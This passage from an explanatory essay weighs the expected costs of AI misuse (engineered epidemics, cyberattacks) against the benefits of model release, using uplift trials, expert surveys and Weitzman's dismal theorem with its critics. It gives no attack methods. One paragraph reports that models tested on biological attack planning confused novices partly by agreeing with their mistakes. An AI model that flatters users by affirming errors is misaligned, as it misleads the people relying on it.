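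Peppin and colleagues also object that information is only an early step, since an attacker still needs materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to release the agent. They knew of no experiment linking help with information to success in these later steps. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people worldwide have the necessary skills and access to materials. Righetti estimates that 89,000 people could engineer a virus today, with a range from 23,000 to 405,000, so the two figures are closer than their conclusions suggest.

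These objections count against confident estimates of a large cost, but they do not show that the cost is small. The studies covered models available up to 2024, and small samples can miss a real effect. Several members of the team work for Cohere and Mistral, which develop language models and have a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

In February 2026, the non-profit Active Site published a randomised trial that filled part of the gap. In it, 153 novices attempted five laboratory biology tasks with help from either a leading mid-2025 language model or the internet alone. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, only 5% to 7% of participants in either group completed the three core tasks, and the models made no significant difference. Participants often named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

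The result counts against mid-2025 models having already produced the gain of 10 percentage points among graduates that Righetti's AI scenario requires. It is much less informative about smaller gains. If the groups were about equal in size, only four or five people in each completed the core tasks, and a 95% interval for the difference would extend seven or eight points on either side of the observed gap.

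A gain within that interval could still be costly. If AI raised L for the science and engineering graduates from 1% to 6%, and everything else in Righetti's model stayed the same, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise by about 0.16 percentage points. At an average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic and $10 million per death, that would add $39 billion a year in expected costs. This assumes that the trial's tasks measure the same ability as L, which is uncertain. A null result from 153 people is therefore compatible with an expected cost anywhere from almost nothing to tens of billions of dollars a year.

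The length of a trial may also matter. Righetti estimates that among people who would spend at least a month on such a project, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. On the survey's figures, though, about 63% of successes among graduates come from people who would work for at least a year. A short trial cannot observe efforts that long, but it does test the help that would matter most to everyone else, since most of them would give up within a few months.

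Newer tests suggest that experts pose more of the misuse risk than novices. Transformer reports that when Google and Anthropic asked specialists to try to plan biological attacks with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally made experts faster but confused novices, partly by agreeing with their mistakes and leaving out details. Most of the biosecurity specialists it interviewed were also more worried about trained attackers than about novices.

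In Righetti's model, helping only experts still raises the risk noticeably. Doubling L for the PhDs alone adds about 0.12 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic. That is close to the 0.1 points in the worked example, although the example counts any attack that kills at least 1,000 people.

AI developers are unsure how large these costs are. In December 2025, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of helping novices to cause severe biological harm. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 with stronger protections but said it did not know how well its test results predicted help in the real world. The historical record is also inconclusive. Biological attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States alone trains nearly 10,000 people a year to PhD level in biology and biomedicine. If attacks are rare because people lack the skill, AI could raise the risk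 considerably, but if they are rare because people lack the motive, better instructions would change little.

### Cyberattacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of different kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They first estimated these factors without AI, using threat reports and past cases. They then estimated how the factors would change with an AI model that had given scores on two tests of hacking ability, and combined the estimates in simulations.

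The estimates for one of the nine models came from a Delphi study, in which nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates anonymously, discussed their differences and then revised their answers. For the other eight, language models took the place of the experts, and a human expert checked their answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the leading AI systems of the time raised expected damage above the level without AI. All four factors contributed, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently gained more. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet, because the methods are new.

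The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. Because quantities, unlike probabilities, are not capped at 1, this disagreement makes the upper end of the total less certain. The language models gave lower estimates of the total risk than the human experts and expressed less uncertainty, so an analyst who used them instead of experts to save money would probably understate the tail.

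Unlike epidemics, cyberattacks cause small and medium-sized losses all the time, which makes their costs easier to compare with the benefits of release. Murray and colleagues cite estimates that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars a year. If the total is $500 billion, a release that raised it by 4% would cost $20 billion a year, which equals the whole access benefit in the worked example, even without a catastrophe. Investigators can count these frequent crimes, so estimates of this part of the cost should improve with time. Rare, very large incidents would add to it, and the α estimated from insurance claims for that tail was below 1.

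### What 272 experts expect

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a larger Delphi study with 272 experts over three rounds (*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The experts judged how likely each of 24 kinds of AI risk was to cause various levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or comparable damage to society.

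The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if organisations and governments carried on as usual. The average for the dangerous AI capabilities category was 21.5%. The weapons and cyberattacks category stayed above 10% even if organisations took practical precautions.

A 10% chance over five years is about 2% a year, twice Righetti's AI-case figure for epidemics. But the categories cover much more than lone attackers, including states, accidents and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. They also overlap, so adding up the 24 probabilities would double-count some risks.

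The definition of "catastrophic" makes it especially difficult to turn these answers into a cost. At $10 million per death, 1 million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the $100 billion financial threshold. A 10% chance over five years implies an expected loss of at least $2 billion a year if participants were thinking of the financial threshold, and at least $200 billion a year if they were thinking of deaths. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent. The category also has no upper limit, so the answers don't distinguish an expert who feared 2 million deaths from one who feared 2 billion.

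The study presents the percentages as summaries of belief, not measured frequencies. It is good evidence that many specialists take catastrophic misuse seriously, but it provides almost no information about the tail.

### Comparing the costs with access benefits

The best available measure of access benefits is Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate that US adults gain $172 billion a year from all AI chatbots together. At $10 million per death, the increase in Righetti's medians costs $120 billion a year, which is less than the benefit. The increase in the approximate means costs about $500 billion a year, almost three times the benefit. Whether costs exceed benefits therefore depends on how the tail is treated, even though both costs come from the same model.

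The benefit figure leaves out users in other countries, while the deaths could occur anywhere. Counting all the benefits might change the result for the means as well. If a single release worth $20 billion gave novices the skills in Righetti's AI scenario, the medians alone would be enough to justify not releasing the model without safeguards. The decision would therefore depend on the evidence that the model had that capability, and not on the tail. The six experts' medians give a much closer result, because 2,000 extra deaths at $10 million each cost exactly $20 billion.

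The relevant benefit is smaller still for open weights, because a closed release already gives most users access to the model. Only the extra value of being able to download and modify it counts. To justify a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion, that extra value would have to be around 0.1% to 1% of the world's yearly economic output.

The benefits of open release may also have a fat tail. Open weights let outside researchers study a model's internal workings, which might help prevent disasters from more powerful AI systems later. Cutting the yearly chance of human extinction by 1 in 80,000 would save 100,000 expected lives a year, enough to offset the deaths in the open-weights calculation. Nobody knows whether open release has an effect of that size. Developers could get some of this benefit by giving safety researchers deeper access to closed models, and open weights may also speed up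 the development of more powerful systems. A supporter and an opponent of release could therefore agree about everyday benefits and ordinary crime but disagree about two very small probabilities, that release causes a catastrophe and that it prevents one.

The table changes only the average toll of an added attack. The other numbers, including the $20 billion of yearly benefits, are the same as in the worked example.

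| Average deaths per added attack | Where the average comes from | Expected misuse cost per year | Does the release pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | The original example | $30 million | Yes |
| 0.4 to 1.1 million | Epidemics, without those above 100 million deaths | $4 to $11 billion | Yes |
| 1 to 4.5 million | Epidemics of every size | $10 to $45 billion | Only if the average is below 2 million |
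| 10 million | Epidemics with AI help in discovering viruses | $100 billion | No |

If the added attacks are conventional, the release passes the cost-benefit test by a wide margin, and even a large error in the probability would not change that. If they are epidemics, the release passes for every average that excludes epidemics with more than 100 million deaths. It fails at Righetti's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths, which includes those epidemics.

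## What does Weitzman's dismal theorem prove?

Whether the release in the worked example passes depends on the average toll of attacks far larger than any on record. Weitzman's dismal theorem gives a reason to doubt that collecting more data would settle that average. The theorem applies when nobody knows the scale on which outcomes vary and nothing limits how bad they can be. The expected value of an extra unit of future consumption then grows without limit as the analyst lowers the assumed minimum level of consumption towards zero, and no finite amount of data prevents this.

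Weitzman proved the theorem in 2009 with climate change as the main example. Twenty-two published studies of how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide left open the possibility of extreme warming. Weitzman used them to make a deliberately crude estimate of a 5% chance of more than 10°C of eventual warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C. The theorem itself contains no climate science. Its model has two periods, the present and the future, and one representative consumer. Consumption today is 1, and C is future consumption after subtracting all damage, so C = 0.5 means half of today's level.

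### The price of a sure unit of future consumption

Economists use a utility function to convert consumption into well-being. Weitzman starts with a standard one:

U(C) = C^(1−η) / (1−η)

Marginal utility, the value of a small extra amount of consumption, is the slope of this function, C^(−η). The exponent η is relative risk aversion, for which Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value. At η = 2, an extra dollar is worth four times as much to people whose consumption has halved, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it. Relative risk aversion is constant in this function, so halving consumption always multiplies marginal utility by the same factor, however rich people were to begin with. Marginal utility therefore grows without limit as C approaches zero.

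The value today of one more unit in the future is

M = β C^(−η)

where β, at most 1, is the weight that people give to the future merely because it comes later. Economists call M the stochastic discount factor. It is "stochastic" because it depends on C, which nobody knows yet. Its average over all possible futures, E[M], is the amount of consumption that people would give up today for one extra unit that is certain to arrive. It works like the price of a bond that pays one unit whatever happens.

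Suppose that β = 1, η = 2, and consumption is equally likely to double or to halve. M is then 1/4 in the good future and 4 in the bad one, so E[M] is about 2.1. People would give up about two units of consumption now for one sure unit later. The bad future accounts for 94% of this amount, because an extra unit would matter most then.

### When people know the spread

It is easier to work with the logarithm of future consumption, Y = ln C, so that M = β e^(−ηY). Suppose that Y follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean μ and standard deviation s. The price is then

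E[M] = β exp(−ημ + η²s²/2)

The price falls if people expect more growth and rises if the future is more uncertain. It is finite for every value of s, because the normal curve falls faster than marginal utility rises. Thousands of economic studies rely on formulas like this one.

However, the price rises very quickly with s. With β = 1, μ = 0 and η = 2, it is 1.6 when s is 0.5, 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 66 million when s is 3. Someone unsure of s has to average over prices like these.

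### When people have to estimate the spread

In reality, people have to infer s from experience. Weitzman models this with Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst starts with a prior, a set of weights on the possible values of s, and updates it with data. The prior is

p(s) ∝ s^(−k)

A larger k gives less weight to large values of s, so k roughly measures what people know before they see any data. The power form follows from the reasonable requirement that a decision should not depend on the units of measurement.

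The analyst then sees n past values of Y, which could also stand for the results of n scientific studies. If v is their average squared distance from μ, Bayes' rule gives

p(s | data) ∝ s^(−(n+k)) × exp(−nv / 2s²)

For large s, the last factor is close to 1, so the weight on s falls as s^(−(n+k)), while the price at s rises as exp(η²s²/2). The average price, E[M], sums weight times price over all s. This product eventually grows without limit, so E[M] is infinite. More data increases n and makes the weights fall faster, but E[M] remains infinite for any finite n because the exponential outgrows every power of s.

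The same result appears in the forecast for Y. Averaging the bell curves for all possible values of s gives

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)² / (nv)]^(−(n+k)/2)

This is a Student-t distribution, which closely resembles a bell curve in the middle but has power-law tails. In the tails, its density falls as |y|^(−(n+k)), so its tail index α is n + k − 1. The 2009 paper gives the number of degrees of freedom as n + k, which is one too many. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, derived the case k = 1 step by step and found n degrees of freedom.

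In the earlier tables of borrowed tails, the expected misuse cost was infinite only when α was 1 or below. Here the price is infinite even if α is 1,000, because the power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. If n + k is 20, moving from Y = −10 to Y = −20 makes an outcome about a million times rarer, but with η = 2 it also makes an extra unit of consumption 485 million times more valuable.

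Weitzman credits two earlier works on the problem. Geweke (2001), in *A Note on Some Limitations of CRRA Utility*, showed that expected utility with constant relative risk aversion can cease to exist after small changes in the assumed distributions or prior information. Michael Schwarz had proved in a 1999 doctoral dissertation that uncertainty about scale produces a power-law tail of order n + k under quite general conditions. Weitzman found Geweke's example independently, extended it, and applied it to catastrophes.

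### A floor on consumption

The infinite price comes from futures in which consumption is almost zero. Weitzman therefore adds a floor, D, which stands for "death", and derives it from the value that people place on survival. The utility of death is set at zero, which changes the utility function to

U(C; D) = (C^(1−η) − D^(1−η)) / (1−η)

for C above D, and to zero below it.

Now let a person with consumption of 1 face a small added risk of death, q. The extra consumption A that would exactly compensate for this risk solves

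(1 − q) × U(1 + A; D) = U(1; D)

For very small risks, A is proportional to q. Weitzman calls the ratio λ. It is the value of a statistical life, measured in units of a person's consumption. Solving for the floor gives

D(λ) = [1 + (η − 1)λ]^(−1/(η−1))

The formula requires η above 1 so that the floor falls as λ rises. With η = 2 it simplifies to D = 1/(1 + λ). Rough estimates put the value of a statistical life at about 100 times consumption per person, so λ is about 100 and D is about 0.01, which means that losing 99% of consumption counts as death. At λ = 1,000, D is about 0.001.

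For a catastrophe that threatens everyone, λ has to represent something like the value of civilisation. Weitzman expects this to be much higher than 100 but has no good way to measure it, and hopes at best to estimate it to within a factor of ten. He considers other ways of bounding the losses more artificial.

### The theorem

With the floor in place, M stops rising once consumption falls below D, and the price is finite. The dismal theorem describes what happens as λ increases and the floor drops. For any n and any k,

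E[M | λ] → ∞ as λ → ∞

The proof works for Y = μ + sZ, where Z has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and almost any shape, not only a bell curve. At any negative value z that Z can take, marginal utility grows exponentially with s, as e^(−ηzs), because z is negative. The weight on s falls only as s^(−(n+k)), so the product grows without limit.

The theorem holds even if Z is confined to a fixed range. If people knew s, they could rule out catastrophes beyond a certain size, but because they do not know s, they do not know where that limit is. The theorem also holds for other utility functions, provided that relative risk aversion stays above some positive number at every level of consumption.

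For a fixed λ, the price converges to its true value as n increases, but for a fixed n, it grows without limit as λ increases. The table shows both effects for η = 2, β = 1, k = 1 and average growth of zero. It sets the spread s, whether known or estimated, to 0.5, which implies about a two-in-three chance that future consumption will be between 0.6 and 1.65 times today's level.

| How people know the spread | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 1 million | No floor |
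|---|---|---|---|---|
| They know it exactly | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| From 50 observations | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | infinite |
| From 4 observations | 10 | 120 | 6 million | infinite |

With 50 observations, the choice of floor makes no difference at any plausible value of λ. The price becomes infinite only because of futures in which consumption falls below a 70-billionth of today's, a level with no practical meaning. With four observations, the price depends almost entirely on λ. The theorem is true in both cases, but it matters only where experience and prior knowledge are limited relative to the stakes. Weitzman likewise says that conventional analysis works if n + k is large enough relative to λ.

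Stronger prior knowledge can also keep the price finite without a floor. Weitzman notes that the prior must then shrink faster than any power of 1/s. If growth is normally distributed, the condition is stricter. The prior must shrink faster than exp(η²s²/2) grows, which an exponential prior does not. The finite price would still depend heavily on the exact prior, so Weitzman regards this as the same problem in another form.

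### What the theorem does not claim

The theorem does not imply that society should spend everything it has to avoid a catastrophe, and Weitzman explicitly rejects that conclusion. E[M] is the price of one small, guaranteed unit of future consumption, not the total people should pay to avoid a catastrophe. The total they would pay is always less than all their consumption, though it can be very large.

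In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000, η is 2, and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that would end life. People start with a utility of 1,000, and the risk lowers its expected value to 995. Giving up 83% of their consumption would also lower their utility to 995, so that is the most they would pay to eliminate the risk. At λ = 100, the same calculation gives 33%. Both figures are finite, but they differ by 50 percentage points because of λ, which nobody can measure.

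In the 2007 working paper, Weitzman also asks whether the theorem, taken literally, would freeze all progress, and whether people should have given up the industrial revolution because of its emissions. He admits he does not know the full answer. In both papers, he advises avoiding the extremes of abandoning cost-benefit analysis and treating λ as an ordinary parameter to look up. He puts the burden of proof on analysts who leave out the tail to explain why it does not matter in their case.

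Critics dispute how widely the theorem applies. In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) accepts that the choice of distribution matters but argues that the theorem holds only under limited conditions that exclude many uncertain situations. Ikefuji and co-authors object to the utility function because a form that suits ordinary levels of consumption may fail near zero, where the theorem depends on it most. Weitzman seems to have expected some of this criticism. In a less technical article, Weitzman (2011) claimed to be far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formal version.

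### How well the assumptions fit AI misuse

Weitzman lists biotechnology, pandemics and "runaway computer systems" among the few risks whose worst cases might compare with those of climate change, and suggests judging each by how much people know about it. Deliberate misuse of AI models is not on the list, but the same three questions about the number of observations, the unknown scale and the upper limit apply to it.

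No AI-assisted attack has killed thousands of people, and only one terrorist attack on record has. The model also counts ordinary outcomes as observations, because a single s governs both ordinary variation and catastrophes. This link is weak for misuse. We can learn little from thousands of bombings or a decade of online fraud about how many people an engineered virus could kill, so the useful n is close to zero.

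The amount of relevant data may not grow much. The theorem assumes that the process producing outcomes never changes, and Weitzman argues that the problem is worse when it does. Misuse does change, because attackers adapt and developers replace their models every few months.

Prior knowledge could compensate for missing data. Weitzman uses this argument to explain why genetically modified crops seem less dangerous than climate change. Evolution has already produced countless genetic variants, and a crop bred for traits that people want is unlikely to outcompete the survivors in the wild. This is less reassuring for a biological weapon, because an attacker would select for harm. Biology still imposes some limits, as the experts in Righetti's survey suggested, but our knowledge of them is far weaker than our knowledge of asteroid risk, because astronomers can calculate orbits and count past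 impacts.

In the climate case, the unknown scale s corresponds roughly to the planet's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, a multiplier that could be very large. The nearest equivalent in misuse is the factor by which a model increases the harm that one attack can do. Many of the factors in Righetti's calculation cannot serve as s because they are bounded. The chance that an attempt succeeds cannot exceed 1, and the number of attackers cannot exceed the number of people. Only severity has no fixed upper limit, so the analogy is best for models that could help design worse pathogens and poor for those that mainly help more people carry out known attacks.

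When severity is open-ended, simulations like Righetti's can give false reassurance. Weitzman warns that a limited number of draws rarely includes the worst cases, and that analysts often cut off the tail before they start sampling. The suggested remedy is to sample the worst cases deliberately, including losses of 99% of consumption or more.

The theorem applies only where losses have no agreed upper limit, and most misuse fails this condition. Weitzman says the problem does not arise if a risk affects only one part of a society's wealth, as ransomware, fraud, and attacks with explosives do. An epidemic or a lasting collapse of essential computer systems could affect everything, so the theorem is relevant to those.

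World population limits the number of deaths but not the value assigned to them. Consumption loss in Weitzman's model is also limited, to 100%, but the price still becomes infinite because the value of the last units of consumption has no limit. For misuse, the equivalent dispute is over what the end of civilisation would cost. Multiplying 8 billion deaths by $10 million each gives $80 quadrillion, but this leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born later, and people disagree strongly about whether and how to count them.

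The analogy is also weak because C is average consumption after subtracting damage, and the theorem depends on futures in which C approaches zero. An epidemic that killed 10 million people would barely change the survivors' average consumption. An analyst could include the deaths by converting them into lost consumption, but one such epidemic would still leave C far above D. The theorem therefore applies only to attacks that threaten most people's survival, which excludes those that kill thousands or even millions.

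### The worked decision with a floor

If world consumption is about $100 trillion a year, the average is $12,500 per person. The $10 million value of a life in the worked example then implies a λ of about 800, and with η = 2 the floor D is a little over 0.1% of today's consumption.

For small risks, the share of consumption that people would give up to avoid the end of civilisation is approximately λ times its probability. The release's access benefits of $20 billion a year are 0.02% of world consumption. With λ = 800, the release therefore breaks even, on this risk alone, if it adds a 1 in 4 million chance a year of ending civilisation. In the example, it adds a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, so it fails the cost-benefit test if more than one in 4,000 of those attacks would end civilisation. If civilisation is worth ten times more than λ = 800 implies,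 the threshold is one in 40,000.

To distinguish these proportions from each other or from zero using a record of attacks, the developer would have to wait for thousands of attacks that each killed at least 1,000 people.

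## Does an infinite expected loss tell a planner what to choose?

In Weitzman's dismal theorem, the price of one small, certain unit of future consumption is infinite. A planner instead chooses between whole policies that change both what people have now and what may happen later. Horowitz and Lange, and separately Karp, argued in 2009 that the infinite price has very little bearing on that choice. Millner's *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (2013) restates their argument in general form and examines how far it holds.

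### An infinite price and a finite best choice

If the first unit transferred to the future is worth an infinite amount, the planner should transfer something, but not necessarily everything, because each further unit is worth less than the one before.

Suppose that the planner can give up a share a of today's consumption, and that people in the future then receive a extra, whatever else happens to them. With today's consumption set at 1 and future consumption at C, the planner chooses a to maximise

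U(1 − a) + β E[U(C + a)]

At the best a, giving up a little more today costs exactly as much as the future gains from it:

U′(1 − a) = β E[U′(C + a)]

Millner proves that this equation has exactly one solution between 0 and 1. Let F(a) be the right side minus the left side, which is the net gain from transferring slightly more.

- At a = 0, F is plus infinity. This is the dismal theorem's result.
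- At a = 1, F is minus infinity, because people today have nothing left and their marginal utility is infinite.
- In between, F is finite, because future consumption can never fall below a.
- F falls steadily as a rises, since every extra unit is worth less to the future and costs more today. It therefore crosses zero once.

Suppose, as an invented example, that η = 2, β = 1, and future consumption will equal today's except for a small chance that it will be zero. The price of the first sure unit is infinite however small that chance is. But the best transfer is finite and shrinks as that chance falls, from 13% of today's consumption at 1 in 100 to 3% at 1 in 10,000 and 0.6% at 1 in a million.

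Karp similarly found that, in a lottery with two outcomes, the best transfer was about as sensitive to the rate at which people discount the future as to the probability of catastrophe. Karp therefore also rejected the milder reading of the theorem, that catastrophic risks matter much more than discounting.

### Nordhaus and the asteroid

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) makes the related complaint that the theorem contains no policy. A decision depends on whether the best policy converges as the analyst includes rarer events. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a geological fault, based on earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of occurring each year. The analyst then adds earthquakes that come once in 1,000 years, once in 10,000 years and so on. In most cases the safe distance hardly changes. If it grows to 200 metres, then 400, then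 1,000, and continues without limit, no best policy exists.

A planner cannot tell from an infinite expected loss which of these will happen. For instance, if no policy could stop the very largest asteroids, their expected harm might be infinite, but it would be the same under every policy and so would not affect the choice.

Nordhaus also uses asteroids for a reductio ad absurdum. He imagines a tiny chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth and reduce consumption to zero, and supposes that deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. With constant relative risk aversion above 1, society should pay whether the chance is 10^−10, 10^−20 or 10^−1,000,000, because any positive probability multiplied by an infinite loss is infinite. The figures vary between versions of the paper. Reason's *Wagging the "Fat Tail" of Climate Catastrophe*, which discusses the 2009 version, gives a chance of 1 in 100 billion,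 a tenth of the first figure in the 2010 draft. The passage from the published article quoted in Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years* mentions only "a huge expenditure".

The asteroid argument is correct for a utility function without a floor, but Weitzman's floor on consumption, set by the value of survival λ, makes the amount people would pay finite. With η = 2, the largest share of consumption they would pay to remove a probability p of the end of civilisation is pλ/(1 + pλ). If λ is 1,000 and world consumption is $100 trillion a year, they would pay at most $10 million to remove a chance of 10^−10. For that amount to reach $10 trillion, λ would have to be about 1.1 billion. The argument therefore refutes the infinite version but leaves open what λ should be.

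Nordhaus also cites actual behaviour as evidence that people do not value avoiding catastrophes so highly. Physicists run collider experiments despite reporting a tiny chance that these would destroy the Earth. According to Chicago Policy Review, an asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs has a 1 in 100 million chance of striking in a given year, and the US government spent $4 million a year on tracking the threat. With the λ of 800 from the worked example, the world would pay far more, about $800 million a year, to remove the asteroid risk. But tracking an asteroid does not deflect it, and one government's budget is a rough guide to what everyone would pay.

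Millner objects that small groups of people make these budgets, and such groups probably leave out the most risk-averse members of society. For a disaster that strikes everyone at once, those members can dominate the total. In Millner's example, everybody has the same consumption C, and a person's utility is

U = −(v + C)^(−φ)

where φ differs between people and is higher for those who fear low consumption more. Every individual's loss is finite, even at C = 0. Millner then lets φ follow a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail, with scale θ. Total welfare becomes infinitely bad once C falls below e^(−1/θ) − v. With v = 0.1 and θ = 1, that happens at 27% of today's consumption.

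As Millner concedes, this result requires a population in which φ has no upper limit. Eight billion actual people with finite losses have a finite total loss. The example still makes it harder to infer society's willingness to pay from a budget or a survey, but it depends on a particular way of adding up utilities, which Millner accepts is also open to dispute.

### When a policy changes only the odds

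The proof that a best transfer exists depends on the transfer being certain. A society that sets aside *a* units for every possible future can never have less than *a*. A stockpile that survived any disaster would come close to this, but most policies don't guarantee a minimum. Millner thinks catastrophe remains conceivable under a wide range of climate policies because carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for so long. Spending on prevention makes a disaster less likely or less severe, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum either.

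Millner therefore changes the problem so that spending a now alters the probability distribution of future consumption. The planner weighs the cost today against the change in expected utility, and the outcome depends on which values of a make the expected loss finite.

- **It is finite at every level of spending.** Willingness to pay is finite and a best level exists, as in ordinary cost-benefit analysis.
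- **It is infinite up to some level d and finite above it.** The first unit of spending has an infinite price, but total willingness to pay is finite. The best level is somewhere above d.
- **It is infinite at every level.** No level of spending short of everything satisfies the condition for a best choice.

To find out which applies, suppose that a shock of size T, such as the rise in global temperature, reduces consumption in proportion to T^(−γ) when T is large. A higher γ means that damage grows faster. With η above 1, the loss of utility then grows as T^(γ(η−1)). For a power law with tail index α, the average of T^m is finite only if m is smaller than α. Expected welfare is therefore finite only if

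α > γ(η − 1)

Millner writes the same condition with the exponent of the density, which is α + 1. If losses grow faster than the shock, a tail index above 1 is no longer enough to keep the expected loss finite, and the tail must be thinner.

Millner takes the tail index from a simple model of climate feedbacks by Roe and Baker. In their model, the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide is a constant divided by 1 − f, where f is the total strength of the feedbacks. Warming exceeds a large value T only when f is very close to 1. If f follows a bell curve, the chance of that falls as 1/T, so the tail index is 1.

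The damage exponent γ is much less certain. Nordhaus's climate model uses 2. With α = 1, the condition becomes 1 > 2(η − 1), so welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5. Millner considers this γ too low, because in the model 5°C of warming reduces output by only 6.5%. Weitzman estimated γ at about 6.7, which, with α still at 1, requires η to be below 1.15. At η = 2, the tail index α would have to exceed 2 with Nordhaus's γ and about 6.7 with Weitzman's.

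If η is above 1.5 and γ is 2, the best policy therefore keeps carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level, provided that some stricter policy makes the tail thin enough. In the Roe and Baker model, no stricter policy does this unless it removes the added heating effect entirely. Lower emissions reduce the warming at every value of f but leave the tail index at 1, so the expected loss is infinite at every realistic level of spending. Millner concedes that these figures describe warming in the very distant future, and that physical limits may bound the warming by any given date.

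Nordhaus's data on economic collapses allow a more direct check of whether expected welfare is finite. If T has tail index α and consumption falls as T^(−γ), then 1/C has tail index α/γ, and expected welfare is finite when this exceeds η − 1. Nordhaus estimated the tail index from falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. It was 4.22 for all large falls and 2.36, give or take 0.75, for falls of more than 70%. At η = 2 the threshold is 1, so expected welfare is finite on either estimate. In the fatter-tailed sample, it would become infinite only if η were above about 3.4.

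This is reasonable evidence about the collapse of single countries, which can still trade and receive aid. It is weaker evidence about a worldwide catastrophe, because the sample contains none. The periods also overlap, so the true uncertainty is larger than the published figure, and the most extreme observations all come from Liberia.

### Weitzman's replies

Nordhaus objected that the utility function gives extreme results when consumption is near zero. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (March 2009), Weitzman replied that Nordhaus's own climate model uses the same function, so if its form at the extremes is arbitrary, the model's moderate policies may be arbitrary too. He took a middle position, arguing that economists should put their best estimates of catastrophic damage into cost-benefit analysis and respect any conclusion that survives changes in the assumptions, but should not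 be surprised if few do.

Two years later, Weitzman (2011) called the infinity a "side show" in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*. An analyst can always remove it, for instance by truncating the distribution or capping losses. Willingness to pay is then finite, but its size depends on how the analyst removed the infinity. Weitzman's rough calculation multiplies the value of a statistical life, set at 200 years of income, by a 1 in 20 chance that warming ends humanity. The result is ten years of income per person, an answer he describes as full of flaws.

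The same article treats an infinite price for the first unit as equivalent, for its purposes, to a willingness to pay all of output. Horowitz, Lange and Karp reject this equivalence, and Millner proves that it fails when transfers are certain. It holds only where the expected loss stays infinite whatever the planner does.

Weitzman also considers a policymaker who gives equal credence to a fat-tailed and a thin-tailed model. He argues that the policymaker should lean towards the fat-tailed model because the consequences of being wrong are so unequal. This seems right when both models give finite expected losses. But if the fat-tailed model gives an infinite expected loss, we face the same problem as in Nordhaus's asteroid example, because the policymaker's overall expected loss is infinite whether the chance that the model is correct is one in two or one in a billion.

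By the end of 2013 Weitzman had given up the literal version of the theorem. *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013) rebuilds it with only two possible futures, one normal and one catastrophic, and asks what society would pay to avoid one more unit of carbon dioxide. As the catastrophe becomes worse and rarer, that amount grows without limit if the probability falls only as a power of the catastrophe's depth, measured as −ln C, where C is consumption. Weitzman calls this an "absurd result" and lists several things that might be wrong with the model, including the utility function, the assumed tail, and the use of expected utility for such extreme cases. He also calls Millner's overall assessment fair.

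Weitzman still warns that a fat tail might dominate the calculation and that there is hardly any evidence about how fat the tail is, a problem the paper calls the "dismal dilemma". This is a much weaker claim than an infinite price, and Nordhaus could accept most of it. They still disagree about how often the tail matters in practice. Nordhaus thinks nobody has yet found a case where it clearly does, while Weitzman puts the burden of proof on those who leave the tail out.

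### What restricted access does to the tail

Millner writes only about climate policy, so the application to AI models here is hypothetical. It uses the earlier worked example, where losses grow in proportion to deaths, so the expected loss is finite exactly when α > 1.

A developer may be able to thin the tail by withholding the capabilities that would make the largest attacks possible, such as help in designing new pathogens, while releasing the rest of the model. Suppose that α is 0.93 under full release, the same as for international terrorist attacks, and that each increase of 0.1 in α costs $1 billion a year in access benefits. The expected misuse cost is infinite until restrictions push α above 1. Above 1, it is $10 million × α/(α − 1) a year, which falls quickly as α rises. The best policy raises α to about 1.03, which reduces the $20 billion in access benefits by roughly $1 billion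 and leaves an expected misuse cost of about $330 million a year.

So the infinite expected cost of full release justifies only a modest restriction here, but the planner would have to know α very precisely. If α under the chosen policy were 0.99 instead of the 1.03 the planner believed, the expected cost would be infinite again. That difference of 0.04 is one standard error of the estimate for international attacks.

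**Restriction may only make attacks rarer.** Vetting users and closing suspicious accounts could keep out many attackers without limiting what the remaining ones can do. Suppose this halves both the added chance of an attack, to 0.05 percentage points a year, and the access benefits. With the α of 1.38 for all terrorist attacks, the expected misuse cost falls from $36 million to $18 million a year. The lost benefits are $10 billion, so full release is better. With α at 0.93, the expected cost is infinite with or without the restriction. Climate policy in the Roe and Baker model has the same difficulty, because it reduces warming without changing the tail index.

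Restricting access to a model may leave the tail of the loss distribution unchanged. If attackers can get equivalent help from other developers' models, they will carry out the same attacks anyway. The restriction then gives up the benefits of access without preventing any attacks. Nordhaus's example of an asteroid that no policy can stop is a similar case.

### Comparing two infinite losses

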